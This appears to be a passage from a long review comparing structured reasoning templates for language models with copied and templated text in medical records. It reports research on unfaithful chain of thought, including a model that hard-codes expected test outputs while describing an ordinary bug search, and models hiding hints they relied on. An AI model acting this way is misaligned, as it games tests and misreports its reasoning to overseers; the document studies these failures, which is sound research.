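In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) let the model explain itself freely in prose. A model then extracts the checkable claims as short formal statements, for instance that a variable has no value at one line and that the program uses it at another. A logic program tests whether the conclusion follows from those statements.

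They first applied this to explanations of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. An agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed only 18 of those 88, mainly because the extracting model kept omitting claims in the text. Repeating the extraction five times and combining the results raised the number confirmed to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. Because the checker never confirmed an invalid explanation but missed most of the valid ones, its approval was informative and its failure to approve meant very little.

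On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, the agent was wrong eight times and the checker caught six of these errors. In all six, the agent had said "equivalent" when the code differed, so a checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught them too. The real checker came fairly close to doing that, recognising only three of the eight equivalent pairs and rejecting three of the agent's correct answers. One of those pairs differed only in using two standard ways of writing the same choice between options, which the formal vocabulary couldn't match.

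A sound explanation needs claims that are true of the code and a conclusion that follows from them. Sistla and colleagues tested only whether the conclusion followed, and left checking the claims against the code to future work. In the Django case, a test of the conclusion alone could have missed a false extracted statement that `format` was the built-in function.

Fully formal proofs have a similar weakness, because a proof checker accepts whatever premises the model writes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) therefore looks for warning signs that a model has misstated a problem, such as a valid proof of a wrong answer, or valid proofs that the same statement is both true and false.

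### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the certificate experiments on models newer than Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The closest evidence is in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including Sonnet 5, on finding security flaws in code. Many of these flaws involve memory, such as when a program tries to use a block of memory it has already released. The models filled in a record that listed each relevant variable and operation, the state of the memory after each step, the rules the code broke and the verdict. A program then checked much of the record against the source code.

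The records contained errors about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. For instance, mistakes about changes in the state of memory appeared in 39% of records in both groups. This makes it risky to treat Ugare and Chandra's gains in accuracy as evidence of better reasoning. But some of the errors may be mistakes in filling in a demanding form that have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

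To test the checks, the researchers planted errors in the records. The program caught every planted contradiction between the findings and the verdict and every error in the order of memory states. It couldn't check whether the model had relied on an unsupported assumption, so another model judged that. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the system caught between 20% and 47% of planted assumptions, depending on the type of flaw. With Mistral Large, it caught at least 90%.

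Hu and colleagues also report that when their system found an error in a record, a model judging the free-form explanation found none about 87% of the time. But the explanations and records were separate outputs, so an error in one may not have been in the other. Their system can check only what a record contains, and they warn that a sparse record may look sounder because it offers less to check. Rewarding models for passing such checks could encourage them to write less.

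### Recording assumptions and objections

The Django file and its line numbers would not have helped a model that never questioned what `format` meant. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format with a place for such assumptions. Besides the claim, premises and evidence, a TRACE record has fields for warrants, the often unstated assumptions that connect evidence to a claim. The idea comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his example, someone argues that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the argument would fail if both of Harry's parents were foreigners. TRACE also records such exceptions, along with criticisms and missing evidence.

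A warrant is prose, but writing it down can make a hidden assumption checkable. If the model in the Django case had written "`format` here is Python's built-in function", a reviewer could have disproved it with one search of the file.

TRACE also has a sensible defence against boilerplate. It labels each part of an argument by whether the source stated it, supplied it when asked, contradicted itself on it or left it out, or whether the evaluator reconstructed it. An evaluator can mark a part as absent instead of inventing something to fill the gap. The record can also end in a decision to defer, with the evidence that would settle the question.

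Chang and Chang present TRACE as a design and make no claim about its performance. The main uncertainty is whether a model would write down the assumption that matters. A model that assumes a meaning for `format` may not identify this as an assumption, and could fill the warrant field with an uncontroversial remark about how Python formats numbers.

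## Copied and pre-filled text in medical notes

A clinician using an electronic record can fill a whole section of a note without writing any of it. Copy-forward starts a new note with the text of the previous one, and copy and paste brings in single passages, perhaps from a colleague's note or a scan report. Templates import current data, and some also insert default phrases describing a normal examination, which stay unless the clinician deletes them.

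Copied text was often true when someone first wrote it, but becomes false as the patient's condition changes. Lee, Narayanan and colleagues describe an example in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026), a study of how surgical teams at a US teaching hospital use their records. A resident recorded that a patient's feeding tube had been removed, but also copied in the previous day's note, which still showed the tube in place. Imported data avoid this problem because the software fetches the latest values for each new note.

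A default phrase may never have been true. Berdahl and colleagues checked 177 emergency notes and found the stock statement that all other systems were negative in 97 of them. Doctors who used it had discussed a median of five systems, compared with four for doctors who listed each system themselves, so the statement was a poor guide to how thorough the doctor had been.

A finished note often doesn't show where its text came from. AHRQ PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses a man whose notes contained his wife's gynaecological history. An earlier physician may have entered it in the man's problem list, and the software then pulled it into later notes. Or the physician may have pasted it from the wife's record into one of the man's notes, then copied that note into later ones.

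### How much of a note someone typed

Epic, a widely used medical record system, stores the origin of every character in a note. Grattan, Florig and colleagues used this feature in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (2026) to analyse 60,127 daily notes from one hospital's medical intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the typed or dictated share fell from 18% to 9% and the templated share from 36% to 33%. The notes also became 21% longer, reaching a median of about 11,100 characters. A typical resident's note therefore went from roughly 1,650 typed or dictated characters to 1,000. Senior physicians in the unit wrote much shorter notes, and their copied share did not change.

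Wang, Khanna and Najafi had used the same feature in 2017 on 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians in general medicine. ECRI (2017) gives their published figures as 18% typed, 46% copied and 36% imported. A conference version of the study, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, gives 18% typed, 50% copied and 33% imported.

Outpatient notes have a different mix of templated and copied text. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) examined 2.7 million notes from Oregon Health & Science University in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. Templates supplied more than half the text in 2018, and copying supplied much less.

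| Notes | Source | Typed | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care residents, 2017 | Grattan and colleagues | 18% | 42% | 36% |
| Intensive-care residents, 2022 | Grattan and colleagues | 9% | 56% | 33% |
| General medicine in hospital | Wang and colleagues, as reported by ECRI | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Outpatient clinics, 2018 | Rule and colleagues | 29% | 15% | 56% |

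The outpatient notes grew longer and more repetitive despite heavy templating. Their median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Over the same period, the median share of words that matched the author's previous note on the same patient rose from 48% to 59%.

The largest measurement of repetition comes from Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of all the text was duplicate. The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for 2020. Slightly under half of the duplicate text came from a different author's note. This method can't separate copying from templates, since two clinicians who use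 the same template will produce matching text without copying.

### Errors in copied text

Grattan and colleagues drew a random sample of 180 residents' notes from 2022 to find out how much of the copied text was wrong. They dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. In the other 173, the software highlighted the copied text and masked the rest. One reviewer compared the highlighted text with the medication record, test results, radiology reports, specialists' recommendations and signed orders from the 24 hours before the note's final revision.

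The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 of the notes (86%) contained at least one. The researchers sorted them into three types:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 (61%) | The plan doesn't mention an antibiotic ordered every four hours |
| Commission | 143 (28%) | The note says a drug is on hold, but the patient is still receiving it |
| Outdated statement | 58 (11%) | The note says the team is stopping a heart drug that it has since restarted |

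Most of the errors, 450, were in the assessment and plan, the part of the note meant to give the clinician's current judgement. Every assessment and plan in the sample contained copied text, and nearly half contained text from another author. In 18 notes, the entire physical examination came from someone else's note. The errors in the assessment and plan included 86 (17% of all errors) in a safety checklist that covers daily basics of intensive care, such as feeding and sedation. Such a checklist is useful because it makes the team reconsider each item every day, but a resident who copies yesterday's answers can fill in every item without reconsidering any of them.

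Outdated statements were somewhat more common in notes with a larger copied share (a correlation of 0.22) and less common in notes with a larger templated share (−0.19). Templates may give some protection against outdated text, because every note in the sample imported its recent laboratory results automatically. But the reviewer checked only copied text, so a note with more of it offered more places to find an outdated statement. The copied, templated and typed shares also add up to the whole note, so when one rises the others tend to fall. Typed text had almost the same negative correlation (−0.18) as templated text, as one would expect if this explained much of the pattern.

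Omissions and errors of commission made up 89% of the total, and neither correlated with the share of any kind of text. A resident who wrote the plan from scratch might also have left out the antibiotic, so copying may not have caused all 521 errors, although each one was in a copied passage or in a plan built from copied text. But the count of outdated statements may be too low. One note included "No new imaging", which the resident had copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. The researchers classed this as an error of commission, but it looks very much like an outdated statement that was true when first written.

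The study covers one unit in one hospital. It had only one reviewer, so it could not test whether a second person would have found the same errors. The reviewer could not check what patients had said about their symptoms, and may have counted some orders that came after the resident wrote the note. The most important limitation for template design is that nobody checked the typed or templated text, so the study can't show that copied text is less accurate than either. It also did not assess whether the errors affected anyone's care.

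### Copying and missed diagnoses

Copied text can mislead later doctors. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, describes a case in which "PE" in an old note meant "physical examination". Later clinicians read it as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The false diagnosis stayed in the record, and the patient eventually had an unnecessary scan to look for a "recurrence".

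There is little evidence about how often this happens. Dean cites a systematic review that found only two studies linking copying to patients' outcomes. In one, patients with diabetes had poorer blood sugar control when the statements about lifestyle counselling in their notes were copied rather than newly written. Some of the copied statements may have recorded counselling that did not happen at that visit.

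The other study, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), examined 190 visits at which primary care clinicians had missed or delayed a diagnosis. Clinicians had pasted earlier notes into the visit note in 7.4% of the cases, or about 14, and copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7% of those, or about five. Copying mistakes therefore contributed to under 3% of all 190 errors. Dean misreads the result as showing that they accounted for more than 35%. Problems with taking the patient's history were far more common, at 56.3%.

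Even the smaller figure is hard to interpret, because Singh and colleagues recorded copying only for visits with a diagnostic error. It is unclear whether clinicians copied more at those visits than at others. The visits also date from 2006 and 2007, well before copied text made up half of many hospital notes. Copying can contribute to a missed diagnosis, but no one has a good estimate of how often it does now.

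### Why clinicians fill notes this way

Some of the filler comes from payment rules. Lee and colleagues interviewed 15 surgeons and other staff and spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams between September 2024 and February 2025. Clinicians named unclear billing requirements as a main cause of overlong and inaccurate notes. One surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less". Another had designed the team's standard templates to meet all the financial and legal requirements. This surgeon gave the skin examination its own entry, believing that under the rules it would not otherwise count towards the required number of body systems.

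Some of these requirements may not exist. A third surgeon had to record the depth and extent of every debridement (the removal of dead tissue) because the hospital's billing coders were convinced that the rules required it. The surgeon was fairly sure they didn't. Lee and colleagues also found clinicians who wrongly believed that certain services required notes organised by body system. Rule and colleagues note that the US agency that runs Medicare had already cut its documentation requirements for outpatient visits from 2019, with further changes in 2021. Those changes did not cover all of a surgeon's work, but people can keep filling in a field after the reason for it has gone if they don't know what the rule says.

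Workload gives clinicians another reason to rely on ready-made text. On days when the intensive-care residents wrote more notes than they usually did, they typed a smaller share of each. The templated share rose (a correlation of 0.23), while the copied share barely increased (0.07). One surgeon told Lee and colleagues that correcting every copied note would take far more time than it was worth, so errors compounded from one note to the next. Another had read in a note that a wound was closed with staples, knew this was false, and had no time to correct it.

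Writers' expectations about their readers also matter. A nurse practitioner in the same study assumed nobody would read the whole note and focused on presenting the case aloud during rounds. A resident said most senior surgeons gave no feedback on notes, although a few read them closely and sent corrections. Lee and colleagues call these tendencies "passive acceptors" and "active editors", and saw the same surgeon switch between them depending on how busy the shift was and how complicated the case was.

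Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational response to a system that requires a separate document for every visit and every author. Much of what matters about a patient stays true for months, and copying it into the latest note keeps it visible instead of scattered across older ones. Telephone notes contain little repetition, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader would have to open about a dozen to find 500 words of new information. The researchers warn against simply banning duplication and would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit and that keeps its earlier versions.

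The argument works better for stable facts, such as a past operation, than for daily plans in intensive care. A diagnosis from five years ago can be worth repeating word for word, but yesterday's drug plan needs checking first. A template could separate the two by carrying over the background and starting the plan empty.

Templates may already replace some copying. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one institution. Participants reported that clinicians in specialties with more structured, templated notes used the copying tools less, while those who had to document their thinking in detail used them more. These reports come from a small group of volunteers, but they fit the low copied share in the outpatient notes. They also suggest that free text about a clinician's reasoning can be copied as much as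 the text in a form.

### A template designed to limit automatic text

Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, tested a template that left more of the work to the writer. It gave the prompt "Pertinent labs include…" and a space to type, whereas an ordinary template might import every laboratory result. The physical examination was also free text. Menus covered standard choices, such as which drug the patient was taking to prevent blood clots, and the template ended with a checklist of reminders about things such as discharge planning. Four US teaching hospitals introduced the template to first-year residents with a lecture on good notes, and encouraged but did not require them to use it.

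The researchers compared 200 notes from before the change with 199 from after it. Of the later notes, 70% used the template. The share that reported only relevant test results rose from 29% to 63%, and the share that mentioned a discharge plan or similar goal rose from 47% to 78%. At the three hospitals that measured length, the average note shrank from 361 lines to 265. Residents also signed their notes more than an hour earlier in the day, so asking them to select the relevant results does not seem to have slowed them down. The share of notes copied from another physician's note fell from 14% to 5%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

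The quality ratings are weaker evidence than the lengths. The average rating for accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5, but the graders were faculty involved in the study, knew which notes came from which period, and agreed poorly with one another. They could consult the patient's full record but had not observed the visits. The later notes also came from the end of the academic year, when the residents had more experience.

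It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the template. At the University of Iowa, 79% of the later notes used it, but overall quality did not improve significantly. At the University of California San Diego, only 21% used it, yet some ratings rose. Within the later period, notes that used the template were about a quarter shorter than those that didn't, which suggests that experience alone doesn't explain the improvement. But residents chose whether to use the template, and those who did may already have been more careful writers.

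Grattan and colleagues note that their findings seem to contradict this study, since notes in their unit were longer and had more templated text on busier days. They think the design and the training probably explain the difference, which seems right. A template that imports every result lets the writer fill a section without reading it. A blank field after "Pertinent labs include…" at least requires someone to pick a few results, although a hurried resident could still pick them badly. It is therefore more informative to know whether a template supplied the content or left the writer to enter it than to know how much of the note came from a template.

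### Notes drafted by AI

Ambient scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note from it, which the clinician then edits and signs. Because each draft starts from a new conversation, clinicians have less need to copy text from earlier notes. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied a scribe in 14 emergency departments run by one US health system. They estimated that 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained copied-forward text, compared with 18.3% of conventional ones. Clinicians had the same updated template for both kinds of note, so the template is unlikely to explain the difference.

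The choice of patients might explain why notes written with the scribe contained less copying. Clinicians decided note by note whether to use the scribe, and the typical user chose it for only about 16% of notes. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have saved it for patients who could give a clear history, and clinicians may copy less in notes for those visits anyway. Emergency notes also contain less copying than the intensive-care notes in Grattan and colleagues' sample, all of which had some.

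Less copying doesn't mean the notes were more accurate. Kashiouris and colleagues did not check them for factual errors, omissions or invented content, and they warn against assuming that visit-specific text has been verified. Copied text is also easier to reduce when software writes the replacement. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, so the scribe replaced some of their own writing as well as copied text.

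Other research gives reason to check the drafts. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of ambient scribes, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error, and another in which drafts omitted or misstated an average of 26.3% of the key clinical elements. Both figures are for drafts that a clinician had not yet corrected. They can't be compared with the finding that 86% of intensive-care notes had errors, because the studies counted different things.

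*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with the final text of 200 notes and found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details about patients' social circumstances, such as their transport needs. Some of those cuts probably made the notes easier to use, but a shorter note may also lack something the next reader needs. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) raises the same ambiguity about the shorter AI-assisted notes in another emergency-department study.

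## Whether a completed template shows how the model reached its answer

No record shows whether a model used a sentence to reach its answer or wrote it to fit an answer it already had, whereas the medical records software Epic can show whether a clinician typed a sentence or pasted it. Researchers have to work this out by experiment, usually by changing the prompt or the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

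Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes from a prompt to an answer. The model can write the relevant information in its chain of thought and work from that text, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer, whatever the chain of thought contains. Both routes are available at once because the model can still read the prompt while it writes its answer. In one failure they try to train away, a model asked to repair faulty code writes a lookup table of the outputs that the tests expect, while its reasoning describes an ordinary search for the bug.

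### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues propose three tests of written reasoning. The invented generator form from the opening section shows how the tests differ. In that example, the model recommended generator A partly because the manager liked it.

Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer. The completed form passes this test because anyone who saw only the form could tell that the answer was A. To measure sufficiency, the researchers show the chain of thought to a different model and calculate how uncertain that model remains about the answer, written H(A | C).

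By their definition, reasoning (C) is complete if the prompt (P) gives almost no further information about the answer (A) once you have the reasoning, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. The generator form has an entry in every field but is still incomplete, because the manager's remark affected the choice and appears nowhere in the form.

Reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer. Someone could correct the fuel figure on the form from 12 to 15 litres an hour, so that A runs out of fuel after eight hours. If the model still recommended A, it was not relying on that line. Reading the form can't establish this, because the test requires changing it.

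Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A model could settle on its answer and then write an argument sufficient to support it, even though it didn't need the argument to reach that answer. It could also depend heavily on what it wrote and still leave out a hint that influenced its answer.

The tests are also hard to turn into reliable measurements. Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions, using only cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to four other models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers expected Qwen to score better on all their measures, but when they measured necessity by blocking the model's access to its chain of thought as it answered, Qwen's answers shifted less than DeepSeek's. They concluded that this measure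 is biased. The measure might instead have been right, because acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, and a model can acknowledge a hint without needing its written reasoning.

### Why a well-filled template is compatible with either route

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with a calculation that ran in parallel. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. If the model filled in a template using that method, it would add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and reach 95. Every entry would be correct, but a reviewer would still have the wrong idea of how the model adds.

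That mistake is harmless, but the same thing can happen when the prompt contains a hint. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to the intermediate value it needed, 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. A template with a field for each step would have contained the same invented value.

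Templates control what the model must write and in what order. Putting the evidence before the conclusion may help a little, because the model then has the evidence in its context when it concludes, whereas putting the verdict first makes justification after the fact more likely. But a model can still pick evidence to suit an answer it already favours, as in the generator and trigonometry cases.

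A template may even remove clues that free text would contain. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four older models. Of the 790 chains that reached the right answer, the experts judged 185 (23%) unfaithful. They could not see the models' computation, so they relied on signs in the text, most often a skipped step. A template that requires an entry for every step would make skipped steps rarer without necessarily changing how the model reaches its answers.

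### Measuring reliance on unstated support

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) comes closest to testing a completed template directly, because nearly all its experiments used one. The models had to solve problems in numbered steps, each with three fields: Subgoal, Reasoning and Result. The prompt's instructions were to use three to ten steps where possible and leave no field empty. The researchers analysed only responses that followed the format. The problems came from MATH (competition maths), the harder Omni-MATH-2, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

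Their measure compares what a step appears to depend on with what the model relied on when writing it. For each step, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the solution and picks out the smallest set of earlier steps from which that step follows, given the question. This set is called the step's support. The template had no field where the model could declare a step's support, so DeepSeek infers it from the text.

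The researchers then calculate how strongly the original model predicts the words of the step when it sees the question and all the earlier steps, the question and only the steps that support this one, or the question alone. If step 5 follows from step 3, hiding steps 1, 2 and 4 should barely affect the predictions. If hiding them has a large effect, the model was drawing on something the argument doesn't account for.

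> D₁ = Σ KL( p(· | question, all earlier steps) ‖ p(· | question, support) )
>
> D₂ = Σ KL( p(· | question, support) ‖ p(· | question) )
>
> Unfaithfulness of the step = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next word or word-part, given what it has already written of the step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The sums run over all the text in the step except fixed labels such as "Subgoal". Unfaithfulness is the share of a step's dependence on earlier steps that its support doesn't account for. If D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 19, unfaithfulness is 5%. The final answer gets a score the same way, and adding up D₁ and D₂ across the response gives a score for the whole response.

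The scores don't seem to depend much on which model picks the support. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek with GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, the new choices largely agreed with DeepSeek's and the scores were similar.

However, the measure doesn't directly capture how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, because the prompt is present in all three situations and the measure compares steps with other steps. A hint could still raise the score by making the support less useful. Suppose a hint in the prompt makes the answer easier to guess, so D₂ falls from 19 to 9 while D₁ stays at 1. Unfaithfulness then doubles to 10%, although the model relies no more than before on steps outside the support.

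### Effects of hidden hints

Liu and colleagues checked the measure by adding private information to the prompt. They told the model it could use the information but must not reveal having received it. In one version, an expert endorsed the model's original answer. In another, the model received an outline made from the subgoals of its original solution. In the third, an expert said the original answer was wrong. For this version, Liu and colleagues kept only the cases where the model then changed its answer.

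| Model and task | Hidden information | Unfaithfulness of the answer step | Unfaithfulness of the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, MATH | Answer endorsed | 3.14% → 5.01% | 17.65% → 17.24% |
| Qwen3 30B, MATH | Outline | 3.14% → 3.40% | 17.65% → 18.92% |
| Qwen3 30B, MATH | Answer rejected | 0.76% → 1.31% | 21.58% → 21.72% |
| Qwen3 30B, Omni-MATH-2 | Answer endorsed | 2.93% → 6.21% | 19.69% → 19.61% |
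| Qwen3 30B, Omni-MATH-2 | Outline | 2.93% → 4.04% | 19.69% → 20.51% |
| Qwen3 30B, Omni-MATH-2 | Answer rejected | 1.16% → 2.01% | 18.32% → 23.43% |
| Qwen3 30B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer endorsed | 5.45% → 7.73% | 25.97% → 24.22% |
| Qwen3 30B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Outline | 5.45% → 6.08% | 25.97% → 32.84% |
| Qwen3 30B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer rejected | 2.66% → 5.11% | 17.60% → 18.17% |
| Ministral 3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer endorsed | 13.92% → 14.99% | 28.41% → 28.08% |
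| Ministral 3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Outline | 13.92% → 12.34% | 28.41% → 35.06% |
| Ministral 3 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer rejected | 14.84% → 32.56% | 22.13% → 32.14% |

The largest change came when an expert rejected Ministral's answer. Unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 14.84% to 32.56%, and the response as a whole also scored much worse. Endorsing the same model's answer had little effect. For Qwen, endorsement mainly affected the answer step and an outline mainly affected the rest, roughly as the researchers had predicted. Many of the changes were small, though. When an expert rejected Qwen's answers on MATH, the rise from 0.76% to 1.31% was well within the margin of error.

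Uncertainty may explain part of the Ministral result. In the models' ordinary responses, unfaithfulness scores were consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An expert who contradicts a model probably makes it less certain, and a model that changes its answer may have been uncertain to begin with. The score could therefore have risen because of uncertainty as well as hidden reliance on the hint.

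Neither the answer's score nor the whole response's score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. A reviewer therefore can't take a correct answer as a sign that the completed steps account for it.

These experiments also can't show how often a template leads a model to disclose a hint without being told to, because the researchers instructed the models not to mention the hints. They do show that models can follow such an instruction while filling in every field.

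### The same tests without the template

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report repeating the tests on MATH with Qwen3 30B, this time without the numbered steps and fields. The model could lay out its reasoning in any format, as long as it ended with a line giving the final answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro then divided the text into steps and picked out the support for each one.

| Score for Qwen3 30B on MATH | With the template | Without the template |
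|---|---|---|
| Answer step, answer endorsed | 3.14% → 5.01% | 9.18% → 18.47% |
| Whole response, answer endorsed | 17.65% → 17.24% | 27.84% → 26.96% |
| Answer step, answer rejected | 0.76% → 1.31% | 7.24% → 8.45% |
| Whole response, answer rejected | 21.58% → 21.72% | 25.95% → 38.12% |

The main purpose was to check whether the measure works on ordinary reasoning, and it seems to. As before, endorsing the answer raised unfaithfulness at the answer step but left it about the same across the whole response, so the template did not create that pattern.

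The templated scores are all lower, but this comparison isn't enough to conclude that the template made the reasoning more faithful. The model marked where each step began and ended in the templated responses, while DeepSeek marked the steps in the others. Different boundaries change what counts as an earlier step and what counts as support. The researchers also scored only responses that got through every stage of the analysis, so the two columns may cover different questions. The comparison was limited to one model and one set of problems.

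A real benefit is still plausible. A Result field makes the model state each finding in a form that stands on its own, so later steps might need less of the surrounding text. But that would lower the score even if the model had decided on its answer before writing anything. The smaller rise after an endorsement could mean either that the model relied less on the hint when it had fields to fill in, or that the template made the same reliance harder to detect. Giving the model the same questions in both formats, and dividing both sets of text into steps in the same way, would at least rule out the simpler explanations.

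### Steps that a model can do without

A model given a template that asks for several steps will usually write several, whether or not the problem needs them. Liu and colleagues looked for steps that led to neither the answer nor anything supporting it. On MATH, these steps accounted for about 8% of Qwen3 30B's dependence on earlier text. In one comparison of only the responses that contained such steps, they took up an average of 140 of 601 tokens. When the researchers deleted all of them and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and task.

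Some of this text may be useful. A reviewer might most value a step that double-checks a result, even though such a step would normally count as leading nowhere because the answer doesn't follow from it. But much of the idle text was probably padding, since instructions to avoid digressions and repetition while keeping essential checks cut it from 140 tokens to 63.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recording how often the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to recover the answer. The table shows results for six of the models on judging whether a film review is positive and on solving school maths problems.

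| Model | Reviews: deletion changes the answer | Reviews: one sentence is enough | Maths: deletion changes the answer | Maths: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
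| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when no single step matters and writing it doesn't improve accuracy. One of their examples is GPT-5.4's analysis of a review that reads "very, very slow". The model wrote five steps, including that the tone was critical and that the writer was dissatisfied. Deleting any one step left the verdict unchanged, and each step on its own was enough to reach it. The steps look a lot like boilerplate, since the same remarks would suit almost any bad review.

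When the researchers wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story, deletion changed Claude Opus's answer 35% of the time, compared with 3% for reviews with a single signal. Completed templates are therefore more likely to contain text that doesn't affect the answer on easy cases, where the model hardly needs to reason.

Basu and Chakraborty believe that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains why models such as o4-mini score so differently. Their evidence is partly circular, because they classified Grok 4 as lacking such training based on how it behaved. xAI had not disclosed how it trained the model's reasoning mode.

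### Whether a removable step was idle

A model can use a step and still reach the same answer without it. Suppose a third generator in the clinic example supplies too little power and runs out of fuel too soon. The model writes down both faults and rejects the generator. If we delete either line, the model still rejects the generator because of the other fault, although it may have used both originally. Barez and colleagues describe research that found something similar inside a model, where one pathway took over when the researchers blocked another.

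Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k independent ways to reach an answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so deletion should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. Deletion changed GPT-5.4's answers on film reviews only 0.1% of the time, so by their calculation the model would need at least 1,000 separate ways to judge each review, which is implausible.

The reply doesn't work, because two ways of reaching the answer are enough to produce a score of zero. If each of the generator's two faults justifies rejection by itself, deleting just one of them won't change the answer.

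Basu and Chakraborty's own results for Kimi K2.5 give another reason for caution. Deleting a sentence from its maths reasoning changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. Yet Kimi got 96% of the problems right when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly, so the reasoning as a whole clearly helped. They call this scaffolding and conclude that the specific steps are interchangeable. But later lines may simply repeat earlier results, or the model may be able to work out a missing line from the ones around it.

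A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the content of the text mattered either. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models, some of them specially trained, solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Writing lets a model do more computation before it answers, and that computation might be unrelated to the words.

Deleting a step can also make it look more important than it was. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain of thought with a missing step is unlike anything the model would normally write, and the model may change its answer because the text is strange. This makes high scores hard to interpret, just as redundancy does for low scores.

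Changing an entry instead of deleting it avoids some of these problems. A template would make this easier, because a program could replace one figure in an evidence field, leave everything else in place and have the model continue. If the model reached the same conclusion after its fuel figure was changed to one incompatible with that conclusion, this would be fairly good evidence that it had not used the figure, provided that no other line repeated the original figure.

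### Asking for fuller reasoning

Requiring a model to explain the purpose of every step may not make its answer depend more on those steps. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 film reviews, asking it to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer was practically unchanged, going from 14.1% to 15.4%.

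A different prompt, which asked for the main indicators of sentiment one by one, raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%. But accuracy fell from 95% to 76%, so the prompt is hard to recommend.

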